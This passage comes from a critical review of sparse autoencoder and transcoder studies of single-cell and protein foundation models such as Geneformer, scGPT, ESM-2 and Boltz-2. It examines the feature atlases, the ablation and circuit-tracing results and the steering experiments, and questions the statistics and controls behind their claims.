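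Researchers also choose how to name features. For a later map of circuits in Geneformer, Kendiukhov compared each feature's direction with the gene embeddings and tested the 50 closest genes. The two methods may give the same feature different names.

### Atlases of Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov trained a separate autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models. Each autoencoder had a dictionary four times as wide as the activation vector and 32 active features.

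| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used | 2,000 K562 control cells | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features that ever activate, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Mean variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Annotated features | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Modules, all layers | 141 | 76 |

Kendiukhov calls this the first systematic application of sparse autoencoders to single-cell models, although *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) had appeared five months earlier.

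The difference in annotation rates could come from the models or from the cells they were run on. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's continuous expression values spread information more evenly across features. However, the Geneformer activations came from a single cancer cell line, while the scGPT activations came from dozens of healthy cell types. Running both models on the same cells would separate the two explanations.

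Of the 336,067 matches between Geneformer features and database terms, 89 per cent came from Gene Ontology and Reactome. Only 2,222, or 0.7 per cent, linked a feature to the known targets of a transcription factor in TRRUST. This doesn't prove that the features lack regulatory content, because TRRUST is much smaller and its target lists are short, which makes significant matches rarer. But most of the labels mean that a feature's top genes belong to the same process or pathway, and co-expression alone could produce that. When Kendiukhov compared the features with CRISPRi data, the features seldom matched the targets of the knocked-down transcription factor.

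Kendiukhov describes the annotation rate as U-shaped across Geneformer's layers:

| Layer | Variance explained | Features annotated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 85.3% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 80.4% | 45.4% |
| 11 | 81.6% | 56.2% |
| 15 | 78.8% | 49.0% |
| 16 | 76.9% | 54.7% |
| 17 | 76.8% | 47.0% |

The rate forms a U over the first 12 layers, but then falls, rises and falls again. Kendiukhov interprets the profile as four stages: molecular machinery, abstract computation, a return to specialised programmes, and prediction. A simpler explanation for the early decline is that activations in the first layers depend mainly on which gene occupies the position, so a list of top genes describes them well. Deeper features depend more on the rest of the cell, which averaging over cells hides. In scGPT the rate varies only between 28.7 and 33.9 per cent, and a second training run would be needed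 to tell how much of that variation is noise.

The modules are groups of features that tend to be active on the same genes in the same cells. Kendiukhov measured this tendency by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

If two features are each active at 1 per cent of positions and both are active at 0.2 per cent, they coincide 20 times as often as independent features would, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log2(20), or about 4.3. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the features into 6 to 12 modules per layer in Geneformer and 5 to 7 in scGPT. The modules in Geneformer's first layer correspond to recognisable themes such as the cell cycle, metabolism and translation.

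Kendiukhov takes the similar number of modules in the two models as a sign that biology, more than the model, determines the number of programmes. But the number also depends on the clustering algorithm's resolution setting. The totals of 141 and 76 are sums over layers, so a cell-cycle module that appears in ten layers is counted ten times.

Between 97.4 and 99.8 per cent of Geneformer features have an "information highway" to a later layer, but this only requires pointwise mutual information above 3 with at least one of about 4,600 features in that layer. Both layers process the same genes in the same cells, so strong associations are expected even if neither feature affects the other.

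### Seventy-fold compression and features invisible to SVD

Kendiukhov counts each of the 82,525 features as a biological concept and divides the total by the length of Geneformer's vectors, 1,152, to get "a compression ratio exceeding 70×". This ratio follows from the design, since eighteen layers with dictionaries four times the vector's width give 18 × 4 = 72, and removing the few features that never activate leaves 71.6. The same arithmetic gives 48 for scGPT. Dictionaries eight times the vector's width might have given Geneformer a ratio of over 140. Each layer has its own vector of 1,152 numbers, so the fair comparison is 4,608 features to 1,152 dimensions, a factor of four that Kendiukhov chose. Nearly half of Geneformer's features have no annotation, so calling all of them biological concepts assumes what the atlas was meant to show.

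Only 2.5 per cent of the features in layer 0 have a close match in layer 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which could mean that the features differ between layers. But Kendiukhov trained the two autoencoders separately, and separate runs can produce different features even from identical data. Training two autoencoders on the same layer would show how many matches to expect when the activations are unchanged.

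The second claim is that 99.8 per cent of the features are "invisible to SVD". Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most. Kendiukhov counted a feature as aligned if its cosine similarity with any of the top 50 axes in its layer exceeded 0.7. Only 189 of the 82,525 features met this threshold.

With 50 axes and 4,608 features, this result was almost inevitable. The squared cosines between one axis and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Since 0.7² is 0.49, at most two of those directions can reach a cosine of 0.7 with each axis, or 100 for all 50 axes. This ceiling is rough because the features are only approximately perpendicular, but it means that around 98 per cent of them would have counted as invisible whatever Geneformer had learned. An even larger share of random directions would count as invisible, because a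 random direction in 1,152 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given axis.

All 1,152 axes together reproduce every activation exactly, and each feature is a direction that a linear probe could find, so "invisible" is also the wrong word. Kendiukhov notes that the autoencoders explain 77 to 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 31 to 38 per cent for the 50 axes, but the autoencoders had 4,608 directions available.

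Kendiukhov also treats the near-perpendicular features as a geometric sign of superposition. Their average absolute cosine is between 0.033 and 0.040, whereas random directions with the same number of dimensions would average about 0.024. Large sets of vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Geneformer may well use superposition, but none of these figures establishes it.

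### Protein features

Researchers can check protein features more directly because databases often record which amino acids form a binding site or a structural motif. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2, expanding its 320 neurons per layer to about 10,000 features. They treated each feature as a detector for each of 433 concepts in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database, and computed the F1 score:

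$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that belong to the concept. Recall is ordinarily the share of the concept's amino acids that activate the feature, which gives low scores to features that activate on only a small part of a concept. One feature activates on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It has no false positives, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raises this feature's recall and F1 to 1.

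In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 for some concept, both on the proteins used to select them and on held-out ones. At most 46 of the original neurons in any layer did. The difference is much smaller as a proportion, at about a quarter of the features and 14 per cent of the neurons. The number of different concepts detected is better evidence for superposition. It rose from 15 for neurons to 143 for features, though a larger set of candidates also has more chances to match a rare concept.

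Swiss-Prot terms cover only a minority of the features, so Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude write descriptions from examples of proteins that activated each feature to different degrees. They tested the descriptions of 1,200 features by comparing the activations Claude predicted from them with the real ones, a test that a description can fail even if it sounds plausible.

ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters, has a dictionary larger than InterPLM's. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers expanded the 2,560 numbers at layer 60 into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. GPT-5 agents wrote a description for every feature, including 2,984 for sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 for catalytic functions.

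Hu and colleagues tested the features on 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes. A linear classifier given only the identities of each protein's 64 strongest features predicted the right class 78.9 per cent of the time. Adding the features' strengths raised this to 85.6 per cent. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding related sequences, scored 80.5 per cent, with the 12.6 per cent of proteins for which it found no match counted as errors. The features contain information about enzyme function, but the classifier didn't use the GPT-5 descriptions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the descriptions are right. The benchmark also didn't include a classifier trained on ESMC's raw activations, which might have done just as well.

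Structure predictors need a different design, because they keep a vector for every pair of amino acids as well as for each one. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 pairs. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, worked on Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins fold and bind small molecules. They used a form of SVD to summarise each amino acid's role in all its pairs, then trained one set of features, $h_i$, to reconstruct both kinds of vector. The reconstruction of a pair is

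$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b$$

This keeps the dictionary manageable, but the formula only adds a term for $i$ to a term for $j$. It has no term for information specific to the pair, such as the fact that $i$ touches $j$ but not its neighbours.

When Migliorini and colleagues counted recall for each whole complex, 53.2 per cent of the test concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 19.7 per cent for neurons in a larger ESM-2. Because the neurons came from a different model, part of the gain may be due to Boltz-2 rather than the autoencoder. In a second test, 291 features explained about half the variance in Boltz-2's own predictions of binding strength ($R^2 = 0.53$). This helps to explain the model but is not direct evidence of how molecules bind.

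The work on antibodies shows most clearly that a feature named for a property may not control it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) looked for features that identify an antibody's J gene, one of the interchangeable gene segments that encode it. A feature's F1 had to be at least 0.2 higher than that of a classifier that always answers yes. For a J gene present in half of the sequences, that classifier scores 0.67, so a feature would need at least about 0.87. TopK features met this threshold and were active in the part of the antibody that the J gene encodes. But amplifying them while the model p-IgGen generated new antibodies did not reliably increase the share with the intended J gene. Some of the features seem to mark a position in the sequence without influencing which J gene the model generates there.

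Ordered autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries, worked better. The first few features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and later features add detail. Amplifying one early feature raised the share of antibodies with the gene IGHJ4, and this share correlated closely with the strength of the intervention (0.94). Similar experiments succeeded in two other antibody models. Ordered features activate more broadly along the sequence, which makes them harder to interpret. The two methods also differed in dictionary size and amount of training data, so the ordering may not be the only reason for the improvement.

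Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that ordinary features often mix several concepts, so they use database labels during training to assign chosen features to chosen concepts. This may produce better controls for designing proteins, but it weakens the evidence about the model, because a feature trained to match a label will match it whether or not the protein model represents that concept as a unit.

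### Do the same features come back?

If features are the model's own units, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should find them again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the overlap between runs was as low as 30 per cent for standard autoencoders. They measure consistency by pairing each direction $a_i$ in one dictionary with a direction $a'_j$ in the other, choosing the one-to-one matching $M$ that gives the highest average similarity:

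$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

TopK autoencoders reached a consistency score of about 0.80 on language-model activations, which Song and colleagues argue makes pessimism about consistency premature. They also prove that two TopK autoencoders must find the same features under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction. Kendiukhov's Geneformer autoencoders are also TopK, but the proof does not apply to them because they leave 15 to 23 per cent of the variance unexplained. The atlas also includes no repeat run to measure their consistency.

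For single-cell transformers, the available result is from Zhang and colleagues, who found that fewer than 5 per cent of autoencoder features recurred in a second run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This is worse than the language-model result but compatible with it, since a dictionary in which every pair matched at 0.8 would have a consistency of 0.80 and no recurring features by this stricter criterion. It would still be unwise to base a biological claim on one feature from a single run.

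An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional activations containing 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. If the same happens in Geneformer, autoencoders would be most likely to miss the features for rare cell states.

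### Labels and random controls

The databases cover well-studied genes best, so features related to cell division or translation are easy to label, while a feature for an unstudied process has no entry to match. In the later circuit map, Kendiukhov found that unannotated features dominated the connections in one Geneformer layer, and criticised earlier analyses, including Kendiukhov's own, for selecting features by their labels.

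Kendiukhov argues that unannotated features are more than noise, citing the 95 to 98.5 per cent of those examined that share a module with annotated features, but concedes that this may be nearly unavoidable when a few modules contain almost every feature.

To test whether labels like these mean anything, Simon and Zou randomly shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds matched single amino acids, which even a shuffled network can distinguish because each has its own input vector. This is strong evidence that the biological concepts in InterPLM come from what ESM-2 learned rather than from the autoencoder or the scoring.

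Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find special directions in trained language models by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values. Shuffling the model's weights does not test this. When they kept every direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, the features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, and worked equally well for editing the model's answers. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction change considerably. When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as proof that autoencoders fail.

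For single-cell models, Zhang and colleagues compared trained TopK features with random directions whose negative activations they set to zero. The random directions matched Gene Ontology and Reactome terms at least as often. This is probably because these models give similar vectors to genes that are active together, so almost any direction will pick out a group of related genes. The activations could therefore contain real biology even if the autoencoder's features describe it no better than many other sets of directions. Zhang and colleagues did find that more targeted methods, including steering, could isolate features whose effect depends on expression level.

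Nobody appears to have published a shuffled-weight control for the Geneformer or scGPT atlas. Limited computing power is unlikely to be the reason, since Kendiukhov ran the whole study on Apple hardware. If Geneformer with shuffled weights still produced an annotation rate near 52 per cent, the labels would reflect the data or the enrichment test. If the rate collapsed in the shuffled model but stayed high for random directions in the trained model, the labels would reflect how Geneformer arranges genes, and there would be no particular reason to treat the 82,525 features as the model's units.

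## Ablating and steering features in single-cell models

A feature's label describes the genes that activate it, but the antibody experiments showed that a feature can track a property without controlling it. Testing whether a feature controls a property requires changing the feature while the model runs. For Geneformer and scGPT, nearly all of this work comes from Kendiukhov, who tested, traced and steered features from the two atlases. Four other groups have published related experiments, but nobody outside Kendiukhov's project appears to have repeated the tracing.

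### Zeroing a single feature

To ablate a feature, a researcher runs a cell through the model up to some layer and encodes the vector at each gene's position as a list of feature strengths. The researcher sets one strength to zero, decodes the list back into a vector, puts that vector in place of the original and lets the remaining layers run. The last step is to compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. Steering is the same operation with a different number. If feature $j$ has strength $a_j$ and direction $f_j$, both change the vector $x$ to

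$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)\,a_j f_j$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the model alone, and 5 makes the feature five times as strong.

The formula assumes that nothing else about the vector changes, which takes some care to ensure. In the earlier two-number example, the autoencoder reconstructed (1, 2) as (1.32, 1.76). Zeroing the one active feature and decoding gives (0, 0), so inserting the decoded vector removes the autoencoder's error along with the feature. The formula keeps the error and gives (−0.32, 0.24). *Steering single features* (2026), which describes experiments on the single-cell model AIDO.Cell, adds the error back. In the tracing paper, Kendiukhov describes inserting the decoded vector and argues that the error cancels because the clean and altered codes pass through the same decoder. The error cancels only if the comparison run also uses a decoded vector.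 Otherwise, every ablation includes the same extra disturbance, whichever feature it targets. The tracing paper also reports a reconstruction $R^2$ above 0.95, while the atlas reports 77 to 85 per cent of variance explained for Geneformer.

In the first test, Kendiukhov took 50 richly annotated features from layer 11 of Geneformer and zeroed each one in 200 cells. The outcome was a specificity ratio, which compares the average logit change at genes that match the feature's label with the average change at all other genes:

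$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{labelled genes}}|}{|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other genes}}|}$$

The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features exceeded 2. In scGPT, at layer 7, the median was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes the scGPT result to the input: the original expression values were lost when the activations were extracted, so every gene entered the model with a value of 1.0. That is plausible, since scGPT's task concerns expression amounts and no real cell expresses every gene equally. Until someone reruns the test with real values, the scGPT figure is better treated as missing data than as a negative result.

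The Geneformer figure is less impressive than it looks. Features get their labels from the genes on which they are most active, and zeroing a feature directly changes the vector only at positions where it is active. The change reaches other genes only through attention in later layers, so the labelled genes should show a larger effect almost regardless of what the feature represents. Subtracting a random vector of the same length at the same positions would show how much of the 2.36 is due to where the feature is active.

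The ratio also uses signed averages, so a rise of 0.3 at one unrelated gene and a fall of 0.3 at another count as no effect. The highest ratios have denominators close to zero:

| Label of the zeroed feature | Change at labelled genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regulation of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Degradation of misfolded proteins | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 |
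| Mitotic spindle (feature 4516) | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
| Mitotic spindle (feature 1023) | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

Feature 1023 has by far the largest effect of the four but the lowest ratio. The two spindle features share a label but push the logits in opposite directions, a difference that can't be predicted from the label.

Kendiukhov contrasts these results with the null results from removing whole heads and MLPs, and concludes that Geneformer's computation is in features rather than components. But the earlier experiments scored attention edges and this one scored logits, so the difference in results may only reflect the change of measure.

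### Tracing effects from feature to feature

Circuit tracing replaces the logits with other features as the thing to measure. Kendiukhov zeroed a source feature, encoded every later layer with that layer's own autoencoder, and recorded how much each downstream feature changed in each of 200 cells. The effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean change across cells}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}$$

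A pair became an edge if the absolute value of $d$ was above 0.5 and more than 70 per cent of cells changed in the same direction as the average. For example, if a downstream feature changes by −0.4, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1 in four cells, the mean is −0.25, the standard deviation is 0.13, and $d$ is about −1.9. All four cells changed in the same direction as the mean, so the pair would be an edge.

The statistic $d$ measures how consistent an effect is between cells, not how large it is. If all four changes were a thousand times smaller, $d$ would still be −1.9. Kendiukhov calls an average $d$ of 1.05 "substantial", but a trained network can produce tiny changes very consistently, so this value doesn't show whether the edges matter for Geneformer's predictions.

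The published graph has 96,892 edges from 80,191 runs of the models, spread over four set-ups:

| | Geneformer, K562 cells | Geneformer, K562 cells, multi-tissue autoencoders | Geneformer, healthy tissue | scGPT, healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source features | 120 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Edges | 52,116 | 8,298 | 5,098 | 31,380 |
| Mean size of $d$ | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| "Inhibitory" edges | 80.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 65.5% |
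| Edges with a shared annotation | 52.4% | 68.5% | 68.1% | 50.9% |
| Shared annotation expected by chance | 8.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 12.3% |

The two middle columns have fewer edges partly because the multi-tissue autoencoders cover only four layers.

Kendiukhov uses "inhibitory" for edges with a negative $d$, where removing the source lowers the target. The term is unfortunate because the source supports the target in these edges, which is the opposite of inhibition in biology.

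The problem appears in one of the showcase circuits, where a DNA damage feature in layer 0 has edges to a feature for DNA unwinding during replication ($d = -5.98$) and to features for two cell-cycle checkpoints, G1/S (−3.2) and G2/M (−2.1). Kendiukhov compares this to the pathway by which a cell detects damage and stops dividing. But in a cell, damage blocks the G1/S and G2/M transitions, whereas in the model the damage feature supports the features named after them. The edges more likely reflect that genes for repairing and copying DNA are active in the same dividing cells. Their direction isn't evidence for the pathway either, because the method can only find edges from earlier layers to later ones.

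### Do the edges connect related biology?

The main evidence that they do is the share of edges whose two ends have an annotation in common. This share was 52.4 per cent for sources that Kendiukhov selected for the quality of their annotations. The journal version reports that with 20 randomly drawn layer-0 sources, it fell to 21.5 per cent in one draw and 26.3 per cent in another. Even the random sources came from features that already qualified as annotated, so the share for a typical feature remains unknown.

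The chance rate of 8.5 per cent is probably too low as well, because it comes from shuffling the sets of terms among all the features in a layer. Some selected sources have so many terms that they will share one with almost any feature. For example, a "nervous system development" feature, which has the most targets of any source in K562 leukaemia cells, shares at least 128 terms with each of seven targets. After the shuffle, such a source usually has a much smaller set, so overlap that comes from the number of terms is wrongly attributed to the edge. Shuffling only among features with similar numbers of terms would fix this.

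Kendiukhov also reports that 91 to 95 per cent of traced targets are targets in the atlas's co-activation graph, and takes this as the two methods validating each other. The March preprint gives the counts needed to check:

| Layers | Features in the later layer that are co-activation targets | Traced targets that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 of 4,576 (89.6%) | 90.6% |
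| 5 to 11 | 4,369 of 4,598 (95.0%) | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 of 4,580 (91.8%) | 91.7% |

Nearly every feature in the later layer is a co-activation target of some other feature, so a random list would overlap just as much. Kendiukhov also notes in the preprint that the two analyses had no source features in common.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the edges merely restate co-expression. Across 31,176 edges, the strongest correlation between any of the source's top genes and any of the target's explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the size of $d$. This shows that $d$ is not simply a measure of correlation between genes. It is weaker evidence that the edges contain something beyond co-expression, because the test compared strong edges only with weaker ones, not with pairs that fell below the threshold for being an edge.

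Geneformer and scGPT agree with each other at the level of broad categories. Both have edges between the same 1,142 ordered pairs of Gene Ontology processes, where chance would give about 107. For 33,301 individual gene pairs that appear in both graphs, however, the correlation between the two models' $d$ values is only 0.10. (How well the edges match ChIP-seq and CRISPRi data is a separate matter, for the comparison with knockdown experiments.)

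Repeating the tracing with fewer cells gave almost identical $d$ values for the edges that survived, but the set of surviving edges was less stable. Judging from the overlaps Kendiukhov reports, the 50-cell graph has about 8 per cent more edges than the 200-cell graph, but only about 59 per cent of its edges reappear in the 200-cell graph, even though the 50 cells were among the 200. Graphs from B cells, helper T cells and macrophages overlapped less, sharing 18 to 26 per cent of their combined edges, which Kendiukhov attributes to differences between cell types. However, those graphs had no cells in common, so they would have overlapped less anyway. Comparing graphs from two separate samples of B cells would have given the right baseline.

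### Every feature in layer 5

To avoid choosing sources by their labels, Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough and measured their effects on layers 6, 11 and 17. This produced 1,393,850 edges, which Kendiukhov describes as a 27-fold expansion of the earlier map.

To make this affordable, Kendiukhov used 20 cells per feature instead of 200 and kept the same threshold. The usual $t$ statistic for whether an average differs from zero is $t = d\sqrt{n}$. A $d$ of 0.5 gives

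$$0.5 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 7.1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$$

A $t$ of 7 is overwhelming evidence even after hundreds of thousands of tests, but a $t$ of 2.2 arises by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Across the roughly 56 million pairs in the exhaustive map, that rate would produce over two million false edges, more than the total number of edges found. The true number of false edges must be lower, because the rule about consistent direction removes some and many pairs could never pass because their target is inactive in all 20 cells. The published numbers aren't enough to work out how much lower. Requiring a $t$ of 7 here too would mean raising the threshold for $d$ to about 1.6.

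The earlier tracing found about 116 edges per layer-5 source in each later layer, and the exhaustive map found 114. This is reassuring, because if noise had only added false edges to the same real ones, the second figure should be clearly higher. But the 50-cell experiment also found roughly the right number of edges, and many of them were wrong. The map may be a fair guide to how many connections a typical feature has, but I would not trust a particular edge in it without retracing it in more cells.

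The 27-fold increase in edges is between two experiments with different designs. The exhaustive paper's table lists 30 source features for the earlier 52,116 edges, but the journal version gives 120, from four layers, which makes 434 edges per source instead of the table's 1,737. The number of sources rose 34-fold while the number of later layers fell from as many as 17 to three, so the growth in edges mostly reflects how much Kendiukhov chose to measure.

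Kendiukhov also overstates the role of hubs, describing a heavy-tailed network in which a few features act as bottlenecks. The 72 best-connected features have between 1,000 and 2,138 edges each, so together they have between 5 and 11 per cent of all edges. That is more than their 1.8 per cent share of features, but too little to make them bottlenecks. The claim that unannotated features dominate the layer is too strong as well. It rests on eight of the top 20 hubs, but 46 per cent of all the traced features are unannotated, so the top hubs are if anything slightly better annotated than average. A search restricted to annotated features would still have missed those eight.

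### Removing two or three features together

Like the effects of heads, those of features need not add up. Kendiukhov removed triplets of features from layers 0, 5 and 11, measured the effects on layer 17, and took a ratio below 1 as a sign of redundancy:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

The median ratio was 0.74 in earlier tests on 20 pairs of features. The ratio averaged 0.59 for seven triplets that each came from a single pathway, and was 0.56 for one triplet that mixed DNA damage with cell division. Of 5,000 measured effects on downstream features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only seven were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed and that the model has almost no synergy, meaning effects that appear only when several features act together.

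Values of $d$ do not add up even when the underlying effects do. Suppose that zeroing any one of three features lowers a target by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between cells, so each feature has a $d$ of −1. Suppose also that the effects are independent and additive, with no redundancy. Removing all three features lowers the target by 0.6 and raises the standard deviation by a factor of √3, to 0.35. The combined $d$ is therefore −0.6/0.35, or −1.73, and its ratio to the sum of the individual values is 1.73/3 = 0.58. For two features, the same calculation gives 1.41/2 = 0.71.

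These are close to the published figures of 0.59 and 0.74. The ratio would therefore appear to show deepening redundancy even in a model where the features' effects simply add. It also hides synergy, because in the example it would reach 1 only if ablating the three features together did 1.73 times the combined damage of ablating them separately. The mixed triplet also suggests that the ratio is a poor measure of redundancy. Features from different pathways should be less redundant with one another, yet its ratio was just as low.

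Some redundancy may be real. In several triplets, ablating the third feature added almost nothing once the other two were ablated, less than additive effects would normally produce. But the features sit in successive layers, so the earliest may instead be acting through the later ones. Reporting the average changes instead of $d$ would do much to separate these possibilities. It would also help with a disagreement between the papers, since Kendiukhov interprets the many negative edges in the tracing graph as a sign that features carry necessary information "rather than redundant" information.

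### Steering cells towards maturity

Amplifying a feature tests whether more of it produces more of the property in its label. Kendiukhov had found 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and amplified each of them up to fivefold in immature cells. The measure of success was whether the output logits $z$ became more similar to the expression profile of the most mature cells, $g_{\text{late}}$, relative to the least mature, $g_{\text{early}}$:

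$$\Delta s = \big[\cos(z', g_{\text{late}}) - \cos(z', g_{\text{early}})\big] - \big[\cos(z, g_{\text{late}}) - \cos(z, g_{\text{early}})\big]$$

| Layer | Features | Share of cells that moved towards maturity | Average shift, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 to 54% | −2.82 to +0.31 |
| 5 | 2 | 43% and 91% | −0.80 and +2.79 |
| 11 | 4 | 0 to 44% | −1.45 to −0.17 |
| 17 | 3 | 100% | +0.96 to +2.46 |

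Kendiukhov takes the last row as causal evidence that late layers drive cells towards maturity, but the 100 per cent is closer to one observation for each of three features than to hundreds of independent ones. Layer 17 is the last layer, so its features write almost directly to the output. Amplifying one adds nearly the same pattern to the logits of every cell, and if that pattern favours mature cells once, it will favour them nearly every time. Selecting features that are most active in mature cells also biases the result. In the last layer, such a feature probably helps to predict the genes those cells express, so amplifying it will raise those genes' logits.

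The experiment needed controls using other layer-17 features with no link to maturity and random directions of the same length, but Kendiukhov reports neither. It also included no features that are more active in immature cells, because all 14 were more active in mature cells. Without these comparisons, there is no baseline for judging the shifts of one to three thousandths.

The earlier layers are more informative. All 11 features from layers 0, 5 and 11 are more active in mature cells, yet amplifying nine of them moved the average output away from maturity. Features in the antibody models showed a similar mismatch between the property they track and the effect of amplifying them.

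### Steering by other groups

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes independent work on AIDO.Cell, using features from layer 12 and a small public dataset of blood cells. About 64 per cent of the features matched Gene Ontology terms, compared with 34 per cent for the model's raw activations. The Geneformer atlas does not include a comparison with raw activations.

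The team then changed single features and looked at which genes rose or fell in the output. *Steering single features* reports that amplifying a B-cell feature raised genes for B-cell activation, and reversing its sign lowered them. Amplifying a viral defence feature, however, suppressed antiviral genes. As with Geneformer's two spindle features, the label shows which set of genes a feature affects but not whether amplifying it raises or lowers them.

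The mirror-image results are weak evidence that the model has a direction controlling each programme, though the write-up treats them as support for this claim. Small steps in opposite directions have opposite effects in any smooth network, whether the direction is a learned feature or a random one. It is stronger evidence that the affected genes belonged to the expected programme, but this result should also be compared with steering along a random direction with the same genes active. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) also reports finding and steering biological processes in pretrained single-cell models.

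Turning one cell type into another takes several features. To move CD4 T cells, mostly helper cells, towards CD8 T cells, which mostly kill infected cells, the AIDO.Cell team used an optimiser to choose the multipliers. *Steering cell identity* gives the objective as the squared distance between the steered cell's layer-12 vector and the average CD8 vector, plus a penalty meant to keep the number of altered features small. After steering, 81 per cent of the CD4 cells were closer to the CD8 average. But the optimiser was set up to reduce that distance, in the same layer where it made the changes. A stricter test would check whether the model's output for new CD4 cells has the expression pattern of CD8 cells.

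### Features for the laboratory as well as the cell

The easiest steering target to check may be technical variation between laboratories. Two laboratories that sequence the same kind of T cell will get somewhat different counts because their equipment, chemistry and sequencing depth differ. A model trained on both sets of counts may represent the laboratory as well as the cell. Researchers usually know which study a cell came from, so they can test whether an intervention removes this difference while keeping the cell types distinct.

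Pedrocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained autoencoders on scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation. They found features for both biological and technical signals, even after pretraining alone. The three models encoded the information differently, which Pedrocchi and colleagues relate to differences in architecture and training. Intervening on features reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' output while preserving the core biological signal.

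This is good support from an independent group for the basic claim that features influence what single-cell models do. It concerns only causes within the model. The 2025 preprint, which covered scGPT and scFoundation, described the features as "causally related" to the model's behaviour. The later version uses "functionally related", which is less likely to be mistaken for a claim about cells.

The preprint also reports that many features captured a cell type in several studies but often failed to unify it into one general representation. A feature labelled "macrophage" may therefore partly reflect how a particular study measured macrophages. Using immune, kidney and lung cells, Kendiukhov found that 99 per cent of scGPT's layer-7 features were more active in at least one cell type. Most cell types in that data come mainly from a single tissue sample, so some of those features could be tracking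 the sample. The labels of hubs in the traced graphs could mislead in the same way. A feature that tracks the number of genes detected in a cell, which mattered so much in Zhang, Yang and Li's transformers, would affect thousands of other features whatever its label. Nobody seems to have checked the Geneformer hubs for this.

### Transcoder circuits in Cell2Sentence

Hosokawa and colleagues at the University of Tokyo took a different route to circuits, one that needs no ablation. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each MLP in a 410-million-parameter Cell2Sentence model, using heart cells. The contribution of an early feature to a later one is the early feature's strength on the given input times the fixed link between their directions:

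$$\text{contribution} = a_i \times \big(f_i^{\text{write}} \cdot f_j^{\text{read}}\big)$$

A link of 0.6 and a strength of 2 give a contribution of 1.2. The method also follows contributions that attention heads carry from one token to another. The researchers start from a feature near the output and keep its largest contributors, then the largest contributors to those, and so on back to the input.

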